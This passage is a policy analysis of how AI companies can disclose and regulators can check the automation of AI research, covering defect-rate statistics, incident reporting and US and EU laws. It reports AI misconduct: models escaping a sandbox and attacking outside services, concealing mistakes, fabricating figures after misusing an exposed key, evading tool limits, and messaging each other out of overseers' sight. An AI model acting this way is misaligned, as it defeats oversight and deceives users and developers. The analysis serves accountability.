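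Meanwhile, a company's capacity to check automated research can shrink. If it needs fewer researchers, it has fewer people to do the checking. Those who remain may lose their detailed knowledge of the code once they stop writing it, and some results may use mathematics they cannot follow.

Automation can also narrow the gap. Researchers freed from routine work could spend more time on review, though Chan and colleagues point out that these researchers may work on capabilities instead. Agents may become less error-prone than people. AI reviewers can read everything the agents write, which no human team could do, but a reviewer built on the same model as the agent it checks may miss the same mistakes.

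### What a disclosure should contain

The ratings of ease and sensitivity below are Chan and colleagues'.

| Item | What the company reports | Ease | Sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission list | What AI may do, and the human approval each action needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Practice may differ |
| High-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to major decisions, and who checked it | Low to moderate | High | Staff may understate AI's role |
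| Researcher time | Share of working time spent on review and other tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate | Time is a poor guide to quality |
| Defect rates | Faults in AI-produced work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies define faults and review differently |
| Subversion incidents | Cases in which AI worked against the research process | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Undetected cases |

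The permission list is the easiest place to start, because a company that uses agents has to decide what they may do anyway. For each kind of action, such as changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data, the company states the default level of approval and any notable exceptions. The list has to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to compare with other companies' lists. "Agents may edit code after appropriate review" is too vague, while a list of permissions for 400 internal tools is too detailed to compare because only the company's own engineers could interpret it.

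Permissions constrain agents only to the extent that the company can enforce them. According to IFP, in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident showed that a company can lose control of models that only its own staff use. OpenAI concluded that capable agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

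Decisions are harder to document than permissions. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. That could be true even if an AI system had proposed all the options, analysed the data and drafted the memo that the executives signed. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that staff fill in a short survey each time they make such a decision, for instance as part of the existing sign-off for a training run. Staff would report whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, made recommendations that people adopted with little change, or raised a risk that altered the decision, and how people oversaw the AI. A regulator would probably have to receive the answers in confidence, since they would reveal the company's strategy.

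A company could measure how researchers spend their time by installing software that classifies what is on their screens. The software should count reviewing AI output separately from directing agents and writing code by hand. Staff may object to it, and it cannot distinguish careful review from distracted review. The regulator would learn more by dividing review time by the amount of work under review. If review time stays at a tenth of the week while agents produce six times as much work, each piece of work gets a sixth as much review time as before.

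A useful incident record covers what the AI system did, when, on what task and with how much autonomy, as well as how the company found out, how much harm the action did or could have done, and why it happened. The cause is the hardest of these to establish. An agent that deletes a test may be hiding a failure or may have misread its instructions, and its written reasoning can be misleading. A company should therefore report how confident it is in its explanation.

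Companies can also instruct a model to sabotage research in a controlled test and count how often their monitoring catches it, or give models opportunities to misbehave and record what they do. These results belong in a disclosure, but they can't replace records of real work, because a monitoring system that performs well in a trial may not cover every team, and some models behave better when they recognise a test.

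### Reading defect rates

Of these figures, defect rates come closest to measuring the gap directly, but they are also the easiest to misread. In this invented example, a company gives some AI-written code changes a full human review and the others only an AI review.

| | Changes | Defective | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First quarter** | | | |
| Full human review | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| AI review only | 600 | 30 | 5% |
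| Total | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |
| **Second quarter** | | | |
| Full human review | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| AI review only | 1,800 | 90 | 5% |
| Total | 2,000 | 94 | 4.7% |

The company had cut the share of changes that got a full human review from 40% to 10%, so about two and a half times as many defective changes got through. The agents wrote defective code at the same rate as before, and reviewers missed defects at the same rate, but a regulator who received only the totals might think that the agents had become worse at coding or the reviewers careless.

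The overall defect rate can also improve while the rates for human-reviewed and AI-reviewed changes both get worse. Suppose that in the second quarter the company had instead given 800 changes a human review and 200 an AI review, with defect rates of 3% and 6%. Both rates are higher than before, but the overall rate is 36 defects in 1,000 changes, or 3.6%, slightly better than the original 3.8%.

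A regulator should therefore ask for the numbers of changes and defects at each level of review, and treat the total as secondary. It should also ask how the company decides which changes get which review. In the example, human review may not be the reason the defect rate is 2% rather than 5%, because the company may be sending its simplest changes to people. If it sends them the riskiest ones, human review reduces defects by more than the difference between the two rates. The company can measure the effect of human review by assigning a random sample of changes to each level.

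Defect counts also depend on who looks for the defects and when. If a company counts defects found during review, more thorough reviewers will make the code look worse. Chan and colleagues suggest recording whether each defect was found during review, after review or in production. A cleaner method is to have a separate team inspect a random sample from every level after approval. Recent work will also look better than older work because people have had less time to find its defects, so the company should compare quarters at the same age, for example by counting defects found within 90 days.

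The second quarter's human-review figure is also imprecise because the sample is small. Four defects in 200 changes is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, so the figure could double or halve by chance. A company that gives few changes a full human review should inspect more of them, or a regulator should pool results from several quarters.

### What companies disclose today

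No frontier developer appears to publish defect rates for each level of review. Companies mostly report individual incidents and the resources they devote to oversight.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it used between 6% and 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the task, according to Scripps News. Claude was involved in 90% of the company's research and development, and roughly 30,000 agents were working there at any given time. The monitoring figure is welcome because few companies give one, but it measures only how much compute monitoring uses, and a monitor could use 12% of the compute and still miss most of the important problems.

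Comparing figures across companies is also risky. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports OpenAI's statement that monitoring can take about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. A company with 1,000 units of compute that uses 200 to run agents and another 40 to monitor them could truthfully report that monitoring takes 20% of the monitored compute or 4% of all compute. Anthropic's range may be higher or lower than OpenAI's figure on a common base, so a standard should specify the base.

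OpenAI also reports 77% more documented human workweeks in its Safety and Alignment area in September than in January, partly from new hires and partly from researchers who transferred in. Growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident. Most of this work is presumably research into making models safer, rather than review of what agents recently did. Even if all of it were review, a 77% increase would be small next to the growth in agents' output, so any improvement in coverage must have come mainly from automated monitoring.

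OpenAI has gone furthest on incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, came with reports on six cases. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes them in some detail:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family put unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, including one for its next instance to ignore the developer's messages.
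- Some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes from users.
- A model looking for revenue data used an access key that somebody had left exposed online, failed to get the data and made the figures up.
- Models uploaded files to public websites to get around the limits of their tools, in one case so that they could cite the file as a source.
- Agents in separate training runs left each other messages in an internal software repository called Artifactory.
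- Agents working together on a spreadsheet shared it through a public website because a badly configured file system kept them from sharing it locally.

The dates are as useful as the descriptions. The Astra case happened on 18 July and OpenAI found it on 9 August, 22 days later. It found the exposed-key case after ten days. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates a file upload to October 2025, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May 2026 as the discovery date of what seems to be the same case. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to find it. A series of such delays would show whether a company's monitoring is improving, and a company would find it hard to produce that record just by rewording a policy.

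Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams investigate and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and twelve for those needing minor investigation. Complex cases, which regulators most need to hear about, have no fixed timetable. The Hugging Face incident would have been one of them, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes.

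The company still chooses what to publish. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's caveats that the six cases are not a full account of what it knows, do not cover the full range of severity and do not show how often such incidents happen. In an earlier case, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the posts but said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Both reasons may be accurate, but together they let a company stay silent about any problem that is common and falls short of a breach.

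OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators, and to propose ways of reporting incidents to the US government. OpenAI's six reports are a good start on what such reports should contain, because they cover most of what Chan and colleagues would record about an incident. Whether the law should require incident reports is a separate question.

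### How these disclosures fail

A company's practice can drift from its permission list without anyone editing the list. Managers may grant exceptions freely, or people may approve requests without reading them. A regulator can look for this in the approval logs. If engineers approved 2,998 of 3,000 requests last quarter, with a median review time of 20 seconds, the human approval the list requires is probably a formality, though very reliable agents would also produce few refusals. The company could test this by adding deliberately faulty requests to the queue and reporting how many the engineers caught.

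Incident counts have the opposite weakness, because honest work can make them look worse. Suppose that agents misbehave 100 times in a quarter and the monitoring catches 20% of these incidents, so the company reports 20. The next quarter, the company improves both its agents and its monitoring. The agents misbehave 60 times, the monitoring catches half, and the company reports 30. The count has risen by 50% although misbehaviour has fallen by 40%. If a regulator or a newspaper punishes the company for the rise, it has an incentive to monitor less.

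Comparing companies by their incident counts is even worse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's recent system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference reflects how much detail each company published in those documents and is almost no evidence of whose agents behave better. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

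A rate is more useful than a count, provided that the company says how much it monitored and with what. OpenAI found instructions to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax. This eightfold fall may well be real, but Astra could also have phrased such instructions in ways the monitor didn't recognise. To check, OpenAI could have people read a random sample of the summaries that the monitor passed as clean, for both models, and publish how many such instructions the monitor had missed.

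Boilerplate is the most common failure in any disclosure regime. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company could answer that it "maintains robust, multi-layered oversight with appropriate human involvement", which would be true whether it reviewed everything or almost nothing. Regulators can make such answers harder to give by asking for figures with stated definitions, changes since the last disclosure, and one example of the oversight stopping something. If a company can't find an example from a whole year, either its agents are excellent or its oversight is poor, and a follow-up question would be worthwhile in both cases.

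Even a detailed disclosure consists of the company's own figures, so outsiders need some way to check them. Disclosure forms that ask for details specific enough to check also make it harder for companies to answer with statements that reveal little.

### How the findings change a standard

Suppose a code of practice requires human review of every AI-written change to the software that monitors a company's agents. The drafters pictured an engineer reading the code. At one (invented) company, a reviewer then spent four hours a week on 10 changes, or 24 minutes each. Two years later, she spends the same four hours on 60 changes, or four minutes each. She now reads an AI reviewer's summary and clicks "approve". The company complies fully in both years, and its published framework hasn't changed.

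The disclosure would reveal this in several ways. Review time per change has fallen by five sixths, and engineers almost never refuse a change. Defect rates would be the most telling evidence. If a random sample of human-reviewed changes contains as many defects as a sample that only an AI reviewed, the human step no longer adds anything that the company can detect, and "human review" in the code means only that a person approved the change.

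The drafters could define review by what the reviewer has to do, such as reading the changed code and being able to explain it. This would restore the old meaning, but reviewing 60 changes a week would take 24 hours of the reviewer's time, so companies would either hire more reviewers or let fewer changes through. The drafters could instead limit the requirement to the few kinds of change where a mistake would do most harm, which the permission list helps to identify. Or they could drop the reference to humans and require a result, such as the company's review process catching a stated share of deliberately planted faults. Of the three, a required result would best keep its meaning as automation increases, but somebody would have to keep the planted faults as subtle as the agents' real ones.

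The evidence could also justify loosening the rule. If AI review catches more faults than people do in some category of routine changes, requiring human review there wastes time that reviewers could spend on riskier work.

Incident reports can also inform other provisions. The US practices of October 2026 have developers run agents behind lists of approved network addresses. In the Artifactory case, the agents communicated through one of the company's own internal systems, which a developer would quite likely have put on the approved list because agents need it to fetch software. Mediafax reports OpenAI's concern that this channel could undermine the assumption that training and evaluation examples are independent of one another. A drafting committee could learn from one such report that blocking outside addresses is not enough, and that a run should not be able to write to a store that other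 runs can read.

The same practices have leaders assess the risk before a training run starts. Surveys of high-stakes decisions would show whether leaders still make that judgment themselves. Chan and colleagues say that significant concerns could arise if AI plays a growing part in high-stakes decisions while the defect rate of its work is also rising. If AI systems write most of the risk assessments and leaders approve them unchanged, the committee might require leaders to record their own reasons for going ahead, or have a second team that did not use the same AI system assess a sample of the runs.

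## Choosing the legal route for disclosure

A company's records of its spending, agents and reviews help a standards body only if the company shares them. Almost everything that outsiders know about automated research comes from reports that companies chose to publish. A government that wants more information has to decide whether to request it or require it, who may read it, whether to break it down by company, and whether companies should report on a schedule or after an event.

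### What a disclosure rule has to settle

Voluntary disclosure is quick to start and easy to change. OpenAI published its agents' success rates in September 2026 without any legal requirement to do so, and sorted the data using categories that Epoch AI had only recently proposed. A statute could not have adopted those categories so quickly. Toner and colleagues report that workshop participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally.

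A company can also stop sharing when the figures become embarrassing. Toner and colleagues add that companies often have little reason to pay to collect this data, that sharing some of it would help competitors, and that companies may select figures that attract investors.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. According to the Associated Press, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An auditor who reports only to a company's board may well improve its safeguards, but does not inform regulators about the company's research.

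A legal duty also covers companies that would not disclose voluntarily, whose information a regulator may need most. In the United States, the fastest way to impose one is probably the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to require reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, and the Commerce Department later proposed to collect them every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rule. An executive order takes much less time than a statute, but the next president can revoke it immediately after taking office.

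Companies' answers can be published or given to the government in confidence. Published figures get more scrutiny. For example, Naam could compare benchmarks with agents' real work only because OpenAI and Google had released data about that work. A confidential report may have just one reader, in an agency with little money. IFP thinks that CAISI, the federal centre now called CAISSI, needs at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its budget. But a company can disclose things confidentially that it would never publish, such as how it divides its computing power. Toner and colleagues suggest doing both, with detailed reports to the government and more general ones to the public.

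Publishing only industry totals protects each company somewhat, but it can hide a sharp speed-up at one company, which is what a regulator is looking for. Suppose there are five developers of equal size. Four improve their models at the old rate and one improves them four times as fast. The industry average is then 1.6 times the old rate, which looks like a moderate speed-up everywhere. A government could publish the average, but it should collect the figures from each company separately.

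The best timing for reports depends on what the government wants to know. If companies file quarterly returns 30 days after the quarter ends, a model that staff began using on 1 January first appears in a return on 30 April. A duty to report specific events can inform the government within days, but it can miss gradual change. Research that gets 10% faster every month, for example, is more than three times as fast after a year, without any one day on which the company had something to report. An event rule therefore suits break-ins, accidents and perhaps the first internal use of a new model, while a periodic return suits trends.

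### Where the proposals disagree

OpenAI appears to want the most disclosure. In September, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Staff who worked on the report argued that otherwise only a few frontier laboratories would see RSI happening.

The policy paper behind that sentence, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), would require less. Under this blueprint for federal law, companies would publish a description of how they track progress towards RSI, with trade secrets redacted. They would share "appropriate" measurements with CAISI, which would pass its findings on to policymakers. So a company could comply by publishing a page about its methods, without any numbers. The blueprint also limits incident reports to deployed models, though in July unreleased OpenAI models attacked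 Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since gone further on incidents. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a model circumvents during development or evaluation, if the model materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or information. That would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He also wants voluntary industry standards straight away, to complement binding rules.

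IFP wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, and publish the documents that set out how models should behave. For research metrics, it would instead rely on industry bodies and on employees pressing their leadership to publish. This approach fits IFP's general tests for policy, which include low cost if the risks turn out to be small and no new apparatus that somebody could misuse. The drawback is that outsiders would learn how a company manages a risk but lack the figures to judge how large that risk is.

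Chan and colleagues would instead have companies report their compute distribution and capital share to governments in confidence, perhaps only as industry totals. Companies would use the same channel to report on AI's role in high-stakes decisions and on incidents in which AI subverts the research. Confidential reporting seems more likely than IFP's voluntary publication to produce the compute figures, because publishing them would reveal a company's strategy to its rivals.

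A duty to disclose confidentially could also apply to emergencies. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, makes four recommendations. One is that developers rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from automated research.

Some companies have opposed new disclosure duties. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. That December, Elon Musk's xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law violated the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets and compelling it to speak.

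A public reporting duty can be challenged on free-speech grounds. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. American courts are more tolerant of rules that require companies to disclose plain facts, so a duty to report how much compute went to experiments is legally safer than a duty to publish an opinion about whether one's research is getting out of control.

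In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the broader argument that legislators choose mandatory disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people. They said each new duty adds to the documents that hardly anyone reads and rarely improves people's decisions. Most of their examples are documents such as loan terms and medical consent forms. A specialist agency with a handful of quarterly returns is in a much better position than a borrower with a long contract, so the argument counts mainly against lengthy public reports. It would also apply to an agency that had nobody to read the returns.

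The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a marked-up commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, objects to the blueprint's timing. It argues that the main duties depend on methods that do not exist yet, including metrics for recursive self-improvement, and that the blueprint covers several years of building in single sentences. This seems right about measures of acceleration, which METR struggled to produce even inside Anthropic. But it is a weak reason to delay disclosing the simplest figures, because a company already knows what it spends on compute and when its staff began using a model.

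### What the laws in force require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if they never release it. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million count as large developers. They must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use and explains how they decide whether to use a model extensively in-house. They must also publish a report, including summaries of their risk assessments, before or when they release a model, but they don't have to publish one for a model that stays inside the company.

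The duty most relevant to automated research requires confidential reports. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. State law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

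How much the office learns depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. In Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the term includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it can include risk from internal research. But, as in Illinois, only risks of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage count. The model must also help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A company whose research has become three times as fast could honestly leave that out of its summary if it thought none of these risks had become more likely.

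SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is again narrow, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without injury, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. A regulator could argue that the attack met the deception test, but the company would make the first judgement.

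New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. After amendments in early 2026, it closely follows California's text. Developers must publish frameworks that cover internal use and report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois' SB 315 has the same basic design and adds a yearly audit. OpenAI's blueprint treats the three laws as an emerging consensus. If so, the consensus includes no duty to report how much research AI does or how fast that research is going.

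Europe has stronger powers, but how far they extend is less certain. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, including ones that arise during development, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these incident reports, depending on the harm. Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each model when they release it. Most of this information stays confidential.

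Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and any other information it needs to assess a provider's compliance. If a company refuses or gives a misleading answer, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

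It is unclear whether the Act covers models that nobody outside the company can use. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and it excludes research and development before that point. One of its recitals (introductory passages that guide interpretation but create no duties) exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. But the same recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company could rely on the exemption, while the Commission could rely on the statement about systemic risk. As Toner and colleagues warned, the Act may also not cover internal use outside the EU, where most frontier developers do their research.

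### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a sudden acceleration months before any report is due. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. Toner and colleagues point out that employees may therefore keep quiet about dangerous activities that no law forbids. Most automated research is legal, so these laws may not protect employees who report it.

SB 53 also covers some conduct that is not illegal. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees that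 nobody reads the agents' work any more may be unprotected unless a general labour law covers her.

The EU's AI Office has run a reporting channel since November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers more people than California's law but a narrower range of reports, which must concern a suspected breach.

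The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress since May 2025, would fill much of this gap. According to IFP, it would strengthen protection for people who disclose AI security vulnerabilities, violations of law, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer could then report a danger without working out which law her employer had broken. She would still have to show why faster research was dangerous, and experts disagree about whether it is.

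### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed federal proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), the Act would set one national standard, with duties that increase with the size of the developer.

IFP identifies three provisions that cover internal models. A developer's public framework would have to describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding to use a model internally. The developer would also have to periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. Finally, it would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether they involved internal use. The first two are close to what California already requires, except that the summaries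 would go to a federal department instead of a state emergency office.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a broader incident rule than California's. It classes both loss of control of a frontier model and theft of a model's weights as critical safety incidents, even if no one is hurt. If an agent broke out of its sandbox and attacked another company, the incident would therefore probably be reportable within three days.

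The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). This power would give the department a strong reason to read the reports, but it could also make companies more guarded in what they report. Toner and colleagues warn of this effect on informal sharing.

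Of the three bills, only the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, treats automated research as reportable in itself. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would designate the models covered, and their developers would report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Reportable activity includes evidence that a model can autonomously accelerate the development of more powerful AI. In the most serious cases, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours.

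But the bill's wording could defeat its purpose. IFP quotes a passage that covers an internal model which, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Agents at frontier companies do research because researchers ask them to. Read literally, the passage would not require a company to report anything if it tripled its research pace with agents that always acted on instructions. The sponsors may have meant only that the model does the work without step-by-step guidance. If so, they should make that explicit in the bill.

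| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
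| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Commerce Department |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | Commerce Department |

None of the three federal bills is law. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Any of the bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House committee that handles the FRONTIER Act, probably with Frank Pallone as chair (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*).

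Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the July bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. It would displace only state laws that are less strict. Under the July version, Saxena reports, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so those states would probably lose the ability to experiment with stricter reporting.

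### One unreleased model under each law

Suppose a large Californian developer finishes training a model with 10^27 operations. On 1 February 2027 its researchers begin using the model for their own work. By 1 May the company is improving its software three times as fast as it was in January. There has been no accident, no outsider has access, and the company decides never to release the model because it is more valuable for research than as a product.

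| Rule | Who would have to be told | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | A summary of the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule |
| RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably much the same | Probably much the same |
| SB 315 | An independent auditor | Evidence that the company follows its framework | Yearly, from 2028 |
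| EU AI Act and code | Probably nobody, unless the Commission asks | Answers to the Commission's questions | By the date in the request |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Department | A summary like California's | Periodically |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department, then perhaps congressional leaders | Evidence that the model accelerates AI research | 7 days after discovery, and 48 hours more for Congress |

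Under current law, the first disclosure would probably go to California's emergency office. If the company reported quarterly, its summary might arrive at the end of March, two months after the researchers started. In it, the company could state that it had assessed its internal models and judged the catastrophic risk to be low. If it believed this, it would not have to mention the acceleration, the new model's test scores or the share of research that AI now does. The public would learn nothing new unless the company materially changed its framework, in which case it would have to publish the revised version within 30 days.

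The Commission could ask about the unreleased model, provided that the company sells other models in Europe. If the company had used the unreleased model to build one of those, the Commission could argue that it needed to know how, to judge whether the company had assessed the released model's risks. But it would first have to suspect that the internal model existed, because a power to request information is most useful when an agency already knows roughly what to ask for.

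Controls on releases would not help either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, writes that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases on criteria it has not specified, but this company never asks to release anything.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would produce the earliest useful notice if Commerce had designated the model and read "unprompted" loosely. But the Act's seven-day deadline runs from discovery. The company might have suspected a speed-up in February, measured it in April, and argued about its cause until June, much as METR and Tadepalli argued about the cause of Anthropic's speed-up. Its lawyers could reasonably defend several of those dates as the date of discovery.

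Suppose that in May a group of the company's agents breaks out of a test environment and attacks another firm without injuring anyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to notify Commerce within 72 hours. Under SB 53, as IFP reads it, the company would not have to report the attack. Lehane's proposal would require the company to notify the victim in writing. None of these rules would require the company to report the three months of faster research before the attack.

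A short amendment to SB 53 or a federal bill could close most of this gap. It would require companies to file a confidential notice within, say, 14 days of staff starting to use a new model extensively for AI research, then quarterly updates for as long as that use continues. The notice would give the start date, the training compute and the model's scores on an agreed set of tests. The company would have all this information on the first day, so the duty would apply without anyone having to decide whether research has "accelerated". For the company above, the notice would be due on 15 February.

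Defining a new model is the difficult part. Companies update their internal models constantly, and a notice for each version would give the agency more notices than it could handle. The rule could apply only when an internal model beats the company's best released model by a stated margin on the agreed tests. Companies would then have a reason to keep scores just below that threshold, and the agency would have to keep the tests hard enough to distinguish one model from the next. The notices would also be very valuable to rivals and investors. If the agency leaked one, companies would probably be much less candid in later notices.

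## Checking what companies report

A company compiles its own figures, whether it publishes them voluntarily or is required to file them by law. Even honest staff can miscount, word a survey so that it favours one answer, or describe a number in the most convenient way. Outsiders can check the figures in several ways, but the more revealing checks cost more and need more cooperation from the company.

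| Check | What the checker sees | Example | Time or staff | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the public report | What the company publishes | Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Days | Omissions are invisible |
| Reviewing a private version | Unpublished passages, supporting documents, answers to questions | Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | A small team, about seven weeks | The company picks the documents |
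| Assessment on site | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic, August to October 2026 | About 28 person-weeks | The company can withhold and redact |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems and staff, continuously | Anthropic, since October 2026 | Six people | The company chooses the evaluator |
| Statutory audit or inspection | Whatever the law entitles the checker to see | Illinois, from 2028 | Yearly | Covers only what the law requires |

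### Public and private versions of a report

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A careful reader of such a report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence and what has changed since the previous report. For example, ai.rud.is noticed that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous uses), which nobody could have found by reading the previous report.

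California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That deters outright lies, but an accurate sentence can still leave readers with the wrong idea. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the August report described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. A reader could just as easily take that to mean a factor of 1.3 or 1.9. To keep pace, a standards body that used to review its rules every year would need to review them every nine months at 1.3 and about every six at 1.9.

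Anthropic gave METR, the nonprofit evaluator, a more informative private version of the report. Its central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Chan and Huamani report that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

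In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed, despite the understatement, that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

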